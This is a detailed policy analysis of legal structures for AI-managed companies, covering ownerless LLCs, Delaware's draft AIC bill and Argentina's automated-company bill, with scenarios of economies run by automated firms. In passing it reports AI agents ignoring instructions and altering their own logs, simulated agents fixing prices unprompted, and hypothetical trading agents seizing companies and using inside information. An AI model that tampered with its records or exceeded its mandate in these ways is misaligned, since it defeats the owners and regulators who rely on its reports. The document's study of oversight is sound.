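Software can also lose its owner by accident. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects the payments. If the record of its ownership disappeared, the program would carry on as before.

Fagan expects this to happen first in narrow businesses. When a program can calculate the right decision, a manager's discretion is worth less, and a company could move the work into a separate entity with detailed written instructions. He adds that no corporation has yet eliminated managerial discretion, because circumstances change in ways nobody can foresee.

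His main concern is tax. Suppose two automated services each spend $8 to prepare a tax return and need $1 of profit after tax. With a 20% tax on profit, the service with a known owner must charge $9.25. If the authorities can't trace the other service's income, it can charge $9. Customers who care only about price will choose the untaxed service, so people have a reason to hide or renounce ownership.

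Fagan would use old property law rules to find an owner. If someone can trace the software to its creator, the creator should usually own it. If nobody can, but it runs on a server that only one person or company uses, it should belong to that user. If it runs on a large cloud provider's machines, he would give it to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody. If the software is not worth capturing, a government or charity could offer a bounty for doing so.

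The cloud rule could reward a thief who breaks into a program and claims that it looked abandoned, so a court or registry would first have to search for the owner and allow time for objections. Under Bayern's method, the LLC owns the program, so giving the program to a new owner would not by itself transfer the company's bank account or vending machines. The law would also need a way to assign the company.

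### A purpose that nobody can enforce

A founder might try to make an ownerless company safe by using the operating agreement to limit it to one narrow purpose, such as preparing tax returns. As long as the program stays within that limit, the limit works much like a written goal in any automated business. But the program might start lending customers money against their refunds because that earns more.

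Fox Rothschild's *Court of Chancery Opinion Addresses the Equitable Dissolution of a Delaware LLC* (2020) explains that a member or manager can ask Delaware's business court to dissolve an LLC when it is no longer reasonably practicable to run the business in line with its agreement. An LLC with no members and no human manager has nobody who can make that request. If two LLCs own each other, each has a member that can make it, but the same program controls both.

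Outsiders are also poorly placed to enforce the purpose clause. A borrower whom the company cheated could sue over that loan, and a regulator could act if the company needed a licence to lend, but neither would be enforcing the clause. They might not know it exists, because operating agreements are private and companies generally don't file them with the state.

The clause works better when the program can check whether a payment serves the purpose. Bayern imagines a company with no members that awards grants for mathematical proofs that software can verify. The program could pay only after verifying a proof, so nobody would need to sue to keep the money from going elsewhere. But a valid proof can be worthless, and if someone claimed grants for proofs of 10,000 trivial theorems, the company might spend everything it had while following its purpose exactly.

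The founder could give an outsider some control. Bayern notes that under the model act, an operating agreement can require a non-party to approve any change to its terms. A mathematics department could hold that veto over the grant-making company. The veto would stop the program from rewriting its purpose, but to deal with the trivial theorems, the department would also need the power to suspend payments and change the rules. It would then do much of a board's work, though it might have no legal duty to do it well. The draft Delaware bill for companies managed by AI takes the simpler approach of keeping an owner.

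## Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company

Bayern's methods depend on gaps in laws written with human owners in mind. Delaware may instead pass a law specifically for AI-managed companies. In July 2025, Governor Matt Meyer signed a joint resolution to develop a trial programme for AI (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025). A subcommittee of the state's AI Commission studied the idea for about a year and produced a draft bill in June 2026.

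*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) is a draft law that would create a type of business called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage it, a single owner would supply its capital, and it would have no board. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) made the public case for it in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay founded Norm Ai, a company that turns laws and regulations into software.

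### An AI manager and a single owner

The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes its own decisions and pursues "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. Under Section 81-301, this agent manages the company and runs its daily business. The company can own property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The owner is called a member, as in an LLC, but an AIC can have only one member.

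The company must have an AI manager. If it loses its agent, the member that owns it must run the business itself and appoint another AI agent within 30 days, or a court may dissolve the company. An owner that catches its agent cheating suppliers therefore has 30 days to replace it. In a trading firm, the owner would have to take over the agent's positions at once, and it might employ nobody who knows how to trade. If a fault in one popular model forced many owners to switch it off, they could all have to take over their businesses on the same day.

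During the trial, only Delaware companies, partnerships and trusts could apply to own an AIC. A corporation that owns one would still have its own human directors, because section 141(b) requires them. Those directors would do most of a board's work for the AIC by choosing its purpose, selecting its agent, reading its records and deciding when to close it. If the owner is an LLC, the people who run it may have to do this without a board.

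The draft also requires an individual to be the regulators' point of contact and an individual, perhaps the same one, to be the member representative, who acts on the owner's behalf. A registered agent, which receives legal papers for the company, must have a person at its Delaware office during business hours. None of these people has a duty to supervise the AI. The member representative must accept the authority of Delaware's courts, but the draft does not make the representative liable for the company's debts.

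These rules block the simplest versions of Bayern's method. An AIC must close if its owner dissolves or goes bankrupt, and one AIC cannot own another. One of two ordinary LLCs that own each other might still qualify to own an AIC, but the LLCs would first have to persuade the committee that controls admission.

### Admission to the trial

The committee would have ten voting members. Four would serve because of the offices they hold: the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with experience in AI, and the Secretary of State would appoint the last two members. Together, the Secretary and the six appointees would hold seven votes, one more than a majority requires.

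An applicant must describe what it wants to test, the risks to customers and others, and how it would wind the test down. It must show that the company will have enough capital, and swear that it can shut the agent off. It also lists any Delaware laws, regulations or licences from which it wants an exemption. The agency that enforces a rule can refuse to waive it, and criminal and consumer protection laws always apply. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, and his colleague Allan Kyle told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which exemptions applicants would request.

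The Secretary of State's office would have ten business days to review an application, and the committee would normally have to decide within 30 calendar days of the filing. That is little time to assess an AI manager, though the committee could take longer and attach conditions. Nobody could appeal its decision to admit or reject a company.

The programme would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24. A company that registered ten months in would therefore have only 20 months left. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

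### What the trial restricts

Sections 8007 to 8010 set the rules for running a test. An AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft limits to companies and other organisations. So Luna could not sell a candle to a walk-in customer, and a robotaxi AIC could not charge a passenger, though it might be able to sell a hotel rides for its guests.

State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee, cited the exclusion of the general public as a protection, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The exclusion protects people as customers, but it does not protect a cyclist hit by the hotel's taxi.

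Before dealing with another business, an AIC must disclose who owns it, when the test should end, and how to complain. It must also say that its owner has a liability shield and that Delaware doesn't endorse the test. If the other business goes ahead, it agrees to take any dispute to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. The company's name must include "AIC" or "artificial intelligence company". These rules suit a supplier that signs a contract, but buyers and sellers on a stock exchange rarely know who is on the other side of a trade. A trading AIC could perhaps give the notice to its broker, but the draft doesn't address this. Job applicants would get no notice, because they are individuals.

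The agent must document every action in a signed record. The owner must keep these records for at least two years after leaving the trial and show them to regulators on request. But some creditors of a dissolved AIC may have three years from a public notice to bring a claim, so the owner could lawfully destroy the records while those creditors can still sue.

The agent writes these records itself. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Fasken, cites recent incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions and altered logs, and asks how anyone could verify compliance from evidence the agent can influence. Bank statements and other companies' copies of contracts would provide a partial check.

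The programme's administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone she chooses, could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved. The administrator would need reasonable grounds to believe that the owner was breaking the law, going beyond the approved test or harming Delaware's residents, or was about to do so. The owner could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs.

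None of the four sections limits the agent directly. They set no cap on its spending and don't require an automatic stop or human approval of large deals. A suspension order would have come far too late to help Knight Capital, which took its losing positions in about 45 minutes.

Some descriptions of the trial include two controls that the June draft does not require. Fasken writes that each AIC's agent must check every activity in advance against limits coded into it, and Griffith mentioned logs that an attorney reviews. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, describes both as parts of Norm Ai's own compliance system. The committee could make such controls a condition of admission, and surely should for a trading firm.

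### How much capital is enough

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized", which the draft defines by five conditions. It must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for its businesses, and pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or short-term securities. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

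Suppose the minimum is $250,000, and an AIC owes $600,000 and has $1 million in assets, including $200,000 in cash. Its assets exceed its debts by $400,000, which is enough, but its cash is $50,000 below the minimum. It cannot pay its owner any profit until it makes up the shortfall. If it cannot raise the cash by selling something, the owner must put in the $50,000.

Armour and Eidenmüller rejected minimum capital as a main remedy and preferred compulsory insurance. The draft instead requires capital and leaves insurance optional, although the committee could demand insurance from a particular applicant. If the minimum is far below the harm a company might do, the AIC will have the same weak reason to take precautions as the one-car taxi company.

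The owner's duty to add capital could matter much more than the minimum capital requirement. Section 81-402 requires the owner to contribute whatever is necessary to keep the company adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce this. If a court ordered an AIC with $1 million to pay $10 million, then on a literal reading the owner would have to supply the missing $9 million, plus the minimum capital. That would take away most of the benefit of limited liability.

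But section 81-303 makes an AIC's debts solely its own, and provides that the owner does not owe them "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which section prevails. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. So he probably did not intend the literal reading, but injured people would have good reason to argue for it.

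### The statement of purpose

If the founder of one of Bayern's ownerless LLCs limited it to preparing tax returns, nobody might be able to enforce the limit. The draft addresses this problem by requiring an AIC to publish a "reasonably detailed" statement of the nature, purpose and scope of its business when it registers. Section 81-204 gives the company power to act only within that statement, and a private operating agreement cannot change it.

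The administrator could enforce the limit by suspending a company that went beyond its statement. Under section 81-601, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company or order another remedy. The owner also has a strong reason to monitor the company, because under section 81-303 the owner loses its protection if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that it "knew or should have known" was outside the statement.

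This standard is stricter than the one Delaware applies to directors. In the Caremark cases, directors were liable only if they knowingly neglected their duties, while an AIC's owner could be liable for carelessly failing to read the agent's records. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez omit this exception from their list of the ways an owner can lose the shield.

However, the draft does not require the purpose to be narrow. Section 81-203 allows any lawful purpose except banking. Delaware Public Media describes the exclusion as covering financial services, but the text is narrower, so a firm that trades shares with its own money would probably be allowed. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He conceded the point ("fair enough") but said he didn't believe a company would do that.

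A "reasonably detailed" statement could cover several unrelated businesses, such as share trading, trucking and dentistry, with a paragraph on each. Section 81-202 also lets the owner amend the statement at any time. The Secretary of State must accept the amendment if it meets the legal requirements and the owner has paid the fee. Under the draft, she has no general power to reject a change because she thinks it unwise.

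The liability rule gives owners a reason to avoid narrow statements of what their AIC may do. An owner whose AIC may only "trade listed American shares" risks having to pay if the agent does anything else. A cautious lawyer would recommend broader wording, such as "invest in, acquire and operate businesses", because it makes that risk much smaller.

The statement also doesn't have to contain the agent's goal. "Selling books and gifts in San Francisco" would describe Luna's business reasonably well without revealing whether it should pursue profit, sales or publicity. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, but not its goal. An owner could tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, as Andon Labs did in its simulation, without putting that instruction in either document.

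During the trial, the approved application would limit the company more tightly than the statement. An owner must apply separately for each innovation, and the administrator can act if the company goes beyond what the committee approved. Amending the statement would not change that approval. But Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that she wants to move the AIC law "out of the sandbox" if the test goes well. If legislators made the law permanent without a similar approval process, the owner could widen the company's limits at any time by amending the statement.

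The draft therefore requires a company to state its purpose but does not require it to have a narrow goal. It could come closer to requiring one if it made owners publish the agent's objective and get approval before adding a new line of business.

### A trading firm buys a trucking company

Suppose Ridgeway, a Delaware corporation with three directors, forms an AIC with $5 million to buy and sell listed American shares. The Secretary of State has set the AIC's minimum capital at $1 million. The agent buys some shares in a small listed trucking company because the company looks cheap. This is clearly within the AIC's purpose. The agent then buys the remaining shares, bringing the total spent to $2 million, and starts running the business.

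The statement does not specify when a large shareholding becomes more than a trade, but an AIC that schedules truck repairs has surely gone beyond its purpose. To raise profits, the agent cancels half the brake inspections. A truck with worn brakes then causes $12 million of harm, which no insurance covers.

The trucking company first pays the $2 million it has. A shareholder would not normally owe the rest, but the AIC's agent gave the order to cancel the inspections, so a court could well hold the AIC liable for its own conduct. The draft helps the injured people by presuming that an agent intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that both the agent and the AIC know whatever the agent could derive from its training, which for a large language model covers a great deal. The AIC pays its remaining $3 million, leaving $7 million unpaid.

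Whether Ridgeway owes that money depends on what its directors knew and what they had filed. The table leaves out the possible duty to add capital, which might require Ridgeway to pay in every case.

| What happened before the crash | Who probably bears the $7 million |
|---|---|
| The trucking business appeared in the AIC's records for four months, and Ridgeway did nothing | Ridgeway, because it knew or should have known |
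| The agent took over the business and cancelled the inspections the day before the crash | The injured people, because Ridgeway had little chance to find out |
| Ridgeway had already amended the statement to include buying and running companies | The injured people, unless they can show that the AIC had too little capital or that Ridgeway broke the law |

The last row shows that Ridgeway could save $7 million by filing a short amendment, without making the trucks any safer. The administrator could still suspend the AIC because the committee had approved only a trading firm, but suspension would not compensate anyone.

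The injured people could argue instead that $5 million was never enough capital for a business that can cause a $12 million crash. If they succeeded, Ridgeway would lose its protection against the claim that the AIC was merely its instrument, but they would still have to win that claim under ordinary law. The first row is also uncertain, because section 81-303 makes the owner "liable" for allowing business outside the purpose without specifying whether the owner owes all the company's debts or only those the unauthorised business caused.

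Ridgeway's directors would probably not have to pay damages from their own savings. Ridgeway's shareholders could sue them for failing to oversee the AIC, but they would have to prove that the directors knowingly neglected their duty, and any damages would go to Ridgeway. The draft makes Ridgeway owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care. But section 81-702 lets only the member, Ridgeway, sue in the AIC's name, so Ridgeway would have to sue itself to enforce those duties, at least until a court put someone else in charge.

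The people who sold the trucking company could also have had a problem if the agent had agreed to buy it by private contract and then failed to pay. The Innovation Attorney expects that a contract would usually bind an AIC even if the agent had exceeded an internal limit that the seller could not see. But section 81-103 treats outsiders as knowing everything in the company's filings, including its published statement of purpose. The AIC could therefore argue that the sellers should have known it had no power to buy a trucking company.

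### The argument over the shield

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning AI-run companies is unlikely to work, and that existing law may not clearly prevent them. They would rather give such companies a legal identity, so that injured parties can sue them and officials can monitor the AI agents. If the United States offers no supervised way to operate, they expect the business to move abroad or to anonymous networks that no court can reach.

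However, people can already sue an ordinary company. If Luna cheats a supplier, for example, the supplier can sue the company that Andon Labs owns. The AIC would add compulsory records, disclosures and presumptions about what an agent knew, but legislators could apply all three to ordinary companies that use AI agents. The argument about moving abroad is even weaker, because a founder who wants to escape the courts is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

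David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *Not putting brakes on*. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that Delaware was trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. Her reply is only partly right. The draft does define where liability falls, in most cases on the AIC alone, but her own article and Zeberkiewicz both describe a shield for the owner.

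*Alternative Entities* (Jenkins, 2026) reports nearly the opposite objection from Ann Lipton, who writes on *The Business Law Prof Blog*. She questions whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended. The owner's duty to add capital partly supports her doubt. If she is right, few companies would have reason to join the trial. Jenkins also asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

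Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thinks the most likely outcome is "an overly generous liability shield" without a well-developed reason for it, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. An AIC protects its owner more than an ordinary LLC does in one way, because claimants cannot hold the owner liable merely by arguing that the company was the owner's instrument, as long as it has enough capital. It protects the owner less in other ways, since an ordinary LLC's owner does not usually have to maintain a minimum amount of capital or answer for business outside a published purpose. Whether the shield is too generous depends largely on the minimum capital, which nobody has set.

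Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objects that Delaware has no overall plan for the harm such companies might do. He hopes officials would refuse to admit dangerous businesses, but points out that the proposal doesn't settle this. Griffith answers that the subcommittee spent a lot of time on protecting Delaware residents. Callahan compares the programme to a fire code, which nobody would scrap just because a fire got through one wall. But a fire code usually requires particular doors, alarms and exits, while the June draft leaves the equivalent precautions to the committee.

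Some supporters argue more modestly that a small trial would show legislators what goes wrong before they write permanent rules. This is the best argument for the bill, but the draft undermines it. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) notes that an exemption from Delaware's freedom of information law would keep many of the companies' records from the public. The committee must publish a final report, but it has up to six months after the last test ends to do so. If the programme started as late as the draft allows and ran its full length, the report could come out up to six months after the law expired. Legislators might then have to decide whether to extend the law before they had seen the final results.

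The state's financial interest also makes people suspicious. Companies registered in Delaware contribute more than $2 billion to its budget, about a third of all revenue. Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez saying that a new type of company could be "a huge benefit" to that income. State Representative Frank Burns sees the proposal as a way to attract more registrations by offering a liability shield, which he thinks would encourage companies to use riskier models. The direct gain would be small at first. At the draft's annual tax of $1,000 each, even 10,000 AICs would bring in only $10 million, about 0.5% of what companies contribute now.

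### Congress asks for the documents

In late October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the U.S. House oversight committee, wrote to Governor Meyer with concerns that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to keep out competitors, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. Comer asked for documents going back to January 2025, including officials' conversations with AI systems, by 9 November.

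The questions about Norm Ai's role are reasonable. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that his company leads the partnership developing the framework for industry, and that she would help decide who gets into the trial. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Norm Ai's legal entity $10,000 for consulting in September. The sum is small, but a company that sells compliance software could gain much more if the committee required such software for admission. Patibanda-Sanchez's department had earlier declined to tell WHYY what agreements it had with the company. Nay is not a member of the subcommittee, and Griffith said its work was separate from the Secretary of State's.

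Meyer dismissed the letter as politics because it came days before an election. He said the state would wait and then do what was right for its people. Richards, Layton & Finger, the law firm where Zeberkiewicz works, replied that practising lawyers have always helped to draft Delaware's company laws. That is true of ordinary company law, where the state's corporate law council usually handles changes, but Griffith explained that the AIC draft went through a separate committee because it is a temporary trial.

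Comer may not be able to pursue the matter for long. Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so he should lose the chair in January. That may not help Delaware much, because incoming Democratic chairs have also promised to investigate AI companies. Burns, a Delaware legislator, said concerns about AI are not partisan. He also warned that the greatest danger to the state's business of registering companies would be a federal takeover of company law.

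At the end of October, the AI Commission still had questions about the draft bill and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it, and Fasken wrote on 30 November that it was pending the legislature's return in January 2027. Because the bill would create a new tax, three-fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it.

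## Argentina's automated company and its human administrator

Argentina's bill would require an automated company to have a human administrator to oversee its operations, corporate lawyers told CNA in July 2026, whereas Delaware's draft requires an owner but no human manager. The lawyers said this made the bill less revolutionary than President Milei's plan had sounded. In a *Financial Times* article in June, he had announced "non-human corporations", in which AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments".

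### What the bill requires

The government sent the bill to Congress on 29 May as part of a rewrite of Argentina's whole companies law, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an automated company as one of any legal type that operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. A driverless taxi company with three human directors would fit this definition. The article also makes the company liable, with its own assets, for damage its systems cause. Injured people could therefore sue the company, but they would recover little if it owned only one taxi.

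Neither clause mentions directors, and people interpret the rest of the bill differently. According to CNA, administrators may use AI to make decisions but must still supervise the outcome. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the original text allowed AI agents to replace people on the board, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister who is promoting the bill, told senators that an automated company is a kind of *sociedad anónima*, roughly a corporation, and keeps all of a corporation's duties (Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026)). But his assurance is narrower than article 14, which covers companies of any type.

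Milei has also suggested that these companies would not need human shareholders. Article 1 of the government's May draft, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), requires "one or more persons" to contribute to the business and share its profits and losses. The company must therefore have an owner, but the article doesn't specify that the owner must be human. According to El Cronista, current law allows other companies to be the owners, as long as humans represent them.

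### A concession that may not require a human

The Senate's committee on general legislation began its hearings on 24 June. Julián Benito Flores, a judge, told the committee that there must always be an accountable person behind the algorithm. The main industrial lobby, the Unión Industrial Argentina, asked senators to take automated companies and DAOs out of the bill.

On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, promised "concrete, physical, human" control. But according to La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado*, she also proposed that the administrative body include at least one *persona jurídica* (legal person) able to control automated systems. Since companies are legal persons, her proposal, read literally, would let an automated company appoint a second company as its administrator, and that company might rely on software too. Bullrich may have misspoken, and the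 wording was still under discussion. Senators who want a human administrator would need to make that requirement explicit in the law.

The promised changes had not appeared by mid-September, according to C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas*. More than thirty civil society organisations then wrote to Bullrich, objecting that the bill would allow companies with only a nominal representative and no documented human supervision. Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reports that they want article 14 and the articles on DAOs removed. They also want article 102, on companies' use of AI, rewritten to require prior, documented human approval of any significant company decision made with AI. They say the government rejected all seventeen minimum conditions put to it at the first hearing.

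By late September the bill had been in the Senate for four months without a date for a vote, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). In December Congress may consider only topics that the president lists, according to El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026), and the bill is not among the eleven in El Día's *Sesiones extraordinarias en diciembre*. Unless Milei adds it, the bill cannot pass before 2027. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, and its title includes the phrase "human responsibility".

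### DAOs that know their members

The bill is clearer about the role of people in DAOs. It would let a DAO register as a type of company whose members hold tokens instead of shares. A company that uses a blockchain only to keep its records would not qualify. Article 260 requires human administrators, and the public registry would record their names. Investors in a registered DAO should be safer than investors in Lido, whom a court may treat as partners with unlimited liability.

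In return, the DAO must identify every member. Its founding document must explain how its software will stop anyone unidentified from acquiring tokens, and removing that check is grounds for dissolving the DAO. Alejandro Ramírez, head of the Inspección General de Justicia (IGJ), the state body that registers companies, told senators that the government had worked on these articles with its financial intelligence unit and tried to follow international rules against money laundering.

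This would be a large change for a body like Lido, because its tokens trade on open markets and buyers do not have to tell Lido who they are. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of Bitcoin Argentina, told CNA he thought it would be hard to get an industry built around anonymity to accept the rule. The president's office replied that anonymous DAOs may continue to operate outside the scheme, without its legal benefits. The scheme would therefore suit founders who want a contract or a bank account, but would do little about founders like Ooki's, who allegedly chose a DAO to escape regulators.

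Ramírez also argued that a protocol, the program that runs a DAO, has no morals, so it will not commit a crime unless someone programs it to, and will always obey the law if programmed to. This is too optimistic even for simple code, since The DAO's program followed its instructions exactly during the theft of 2016. The argument is weaker still for AI agents, since some of those in Andon Labs' simulations fixed prices although nobody had told them to.

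### Harari's objection

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari responded to Milei's article by warning that giving AI too much power may reduce corporate accountability. In *Milei vs. Harari*, Tomeo (2026) agrees at least that innovation should not become an excuse to weaken legal principles that have worked for decades.

Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped to write the bill, answers that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. The example supports the modest reading of article 14, but it doesn't meet Harari's objection, because a supermarket that replaces its cashiers still has directors who answer for it. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that Sturzenegger saw no reason to think the new companies would be less safe. Yet he also called the plan an "experiment" and, according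 to the organisations' letter, admitted that Argentine company law had no comparable precedent. Because there is no record to examine, the fact that he saw no reason for worry is weak reassurance. Another defender, Emiliano Kargieman, told the committee that autonomous companies need more regulation than traditional ones.

The best defence of the bill is that it changes less than Milei claimed. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, considers the proposal bold but thinks that removing people altogether would be "too wild a first step". He sees the bill mainly as recognition that a business might run without staff. If he is right, and if the human administrator has real work to do, Harari's objection applies more to Milei's article than to the bill.

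### What one person adds

Suppose an automated company prepares tax returns, and its AI agent starts claiming deductions that customers aren't entitled to. Customers can already sue the company, but a human administrator also gives the tax authority someone to question about when the company learned of the problem and what it did next. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) lists proof among the hardest legal problems for a business with no human operators, along with deciding whose will the company's acts express. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* argues that a person should always be able to explain why the company made a decision.

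A court can also send an administrator to prison or ban them from running companies. Even without that threat, an administrator who sees the false deductions may refuse to file the returns out of conscience, or may resign and report the deductions because no later employer would want someone who had allowed them.

The administrator's savings would rarely cover a large claim. The organisations that wrote to Bullrich want any future law on AI-run companies to include insurance and compulsory audits.

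### Blame without control

All these benefits depend on the administrator knowing what the company is doing. A professional who works 160 hours a month and administers forty companies can give each one four hours a month. If the agent at one of them makes 1,000 decisions a day, the administrator will see almost none of them, but will still be the registered administrator when something goes wrong.

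The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system and whoever built it. A nominal director may be a cheap way for an owner to get this kind of protection.

Harsher penalties do not necessarily produce better supervision. Suppose a delivery company has a 1% chance each year of a serious accident, after which its administrator must pay a $100,000 penalty. Careful checks would halve the risk but take 50 hours a year, which the administrator values at $2,000. The checks would save the administrator only $500 a year in expected penalties. A selfish administrator would skip them and ask for $1,000 more in annual pay to cover the expected penalty.

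If the law instead penalised only administrators who had skipped the checks, doing them would save the full $1,000. That is still too little, but a penalty above $200,000 would be enough, compared with $400,000 under the first rule. The second rule is also fairer, because it doesn't punish administrators for accidents the checks could not have prevented. It requires a record of what the administrator did, which is a good argument for the documentation the organisations want in article 102.

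Records can also lack substance, as did the certificate that Knight Capital's chief executive signed. Prior approval can fail, as it did when a human assistant gave a Waymo car wrong information about a school bus in Austin. Andon Labs' staff did better when they corrected Luna's mistakes about labour law, but several people were watching one small shop. Investigators examined the Knight Capital and Waymo cases because something had gone wrong, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often a single supervisor would succeed.

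### Whether a narrow goal makes the job easier

Even an attentive administrator can make a good system worse. Suppose an agent gets 990 of every 1,000 decisions right. The administrator reviews them all and corrects eight of the ten mistakes, but wrongly overrules 5% of the correct decisions, which adds about fifty mistakes. If the business has a clear test of a good decision, the administrator might wrongly overrule only 0.5%, adding about five.

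| Who decides | Agent's mistakes left | Mistakes the administrator adds | Total per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent and administrator, no clear test | 2 | about 50 | about 52 |
| Agent and administrator, clear test | 2 | about 5 | about 7 |

An administrator in the second row would soon learn that most objections were wrong and might reasonably stop objecting. The result also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Keeping a truck with good brakes in the depot for an hour does much less harm than sending out one with bad brakes, so an administrator can accept many false alarms about brakes.

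A narrow goal helps most where someone can check the work against a rule or a receipt. On a tax return, for example, a reviewer can check that each deduction has a supporting document. Narrowness also makes it easier to choose which decisions to review, since reviewing 1,000 of them at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours. At the Stockholm café, software could have held back any order far larger than usual, and a person would have seen the 3,000 rubber gloves before the agent bought them. Such a filter would not have caught Mona's decision to stop buying fresh food, because it would only check orders that were placed, so the administrator would have had to visit at lunchtime to notice the problem.

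A trading firm has an even narrower goal, but nobody can approve each of its orders. The law would have to treat the firm's loss limits as the significant decisions that need human approval, because signing off on the day's trades would add nothing.

The bill does not limit automated companies to businesses that one person could supervise. El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reports that a company's purpose could be broad and cover unconnected activities. Ámbito reports that the IGJ has already brought in part of this by resolution, without waiting for Congress. A person hired to oversee a taxi fleet could therefore find that the company had started trading shares or preparing tax returns. Bullrich's proposal would require an administrator competent to control automated systems, but someone who understands the software may still fail to recognise a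 false tax deduction or dangerous brakes.

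## Scenarios in which many companies run without human boards

A person supervising one automated company can at least read its records and ask what it is doing. If most companies ran themselves, people could lose their say over what the economy as a whole produces, even if each company kept to its stated purpose and obeyed the law. Several writers have described how this might happen. We can compare some steps in their scenarios with how automated businesses behave today, though the scenarios themselves are not evidence.

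### What "maximise return" allows

In Benedict's scenario, a trading organisation starts work one morning with the sole goal of maximising return on investment. Its AI agents look for new markets as well as good trades, and by noon it owns large stakes in a dozen companies. It then illegally uses inside knowledge to trade ahead of other investors. Its owners have hidden their identities with blockchain technology, so the authorities can't find anyone to question.

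An instruction to maximise return on investment gives an organisation a very narrow measure of success but hardly limits what it may do, because almost anything money can buy might raise the return. For a goal to be narrow, it must have a simple measure and also confine the organisation to a single line of business.

| Instruction | Measure of success | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise return | One number | Almost anything that money can buy |
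| Maximise return by trading listed shares, with at most 2% of any company | One number | Buy and sell shares without taking control |
| Prepare customers' tax returns correctly | A few numbers | Fill in and file forms |

Suppose a fund has $100 million and finds a badly run company worth $40 million. Under the first instruction, it can buy 51% for $20.4 million and replace the managers. Under the second, it can spend only $800,000 on the company's shares. This limit may cost the owner some profit, because the fund has to pass up profitable takeovers. Owners therefore have a reason to allow the fund a wide range of methods, especially if outsiders would bear some of the harm. Watson points out that human boards can also neglect harm to outsiders when they concentrate on the value of the company's capital.

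Benedict would require such organisations to keep records that the public can audit, and he suggests using AI systems to monitor them in real time and alert regulators. Those measures would help to catch illegal trades. Limiting the means each company may use would prevent takeovers by a single company, but not by several together. If 26 separate funds each buy 2% of a company, together they hold 52%. If all 26 rent the same software, they may well vote their shares the same way without agreeing to. One program would then in effect control the company, even though each fund had kept to its narrow instruction.

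### A history written from 2041

*A brief history of the automated corporation* is an essay that looks back from an imagined 2041. In the late 2020s, companies collect data on how they want each task done and rearrange their work so that software can do it. By the early to mid-2030s, AI systems also advise on what to automate next. Human managers watch for errors at first, but software soon does most of this too. Companies that adopt the technology slowly can't match their rivals' prices, and many close.

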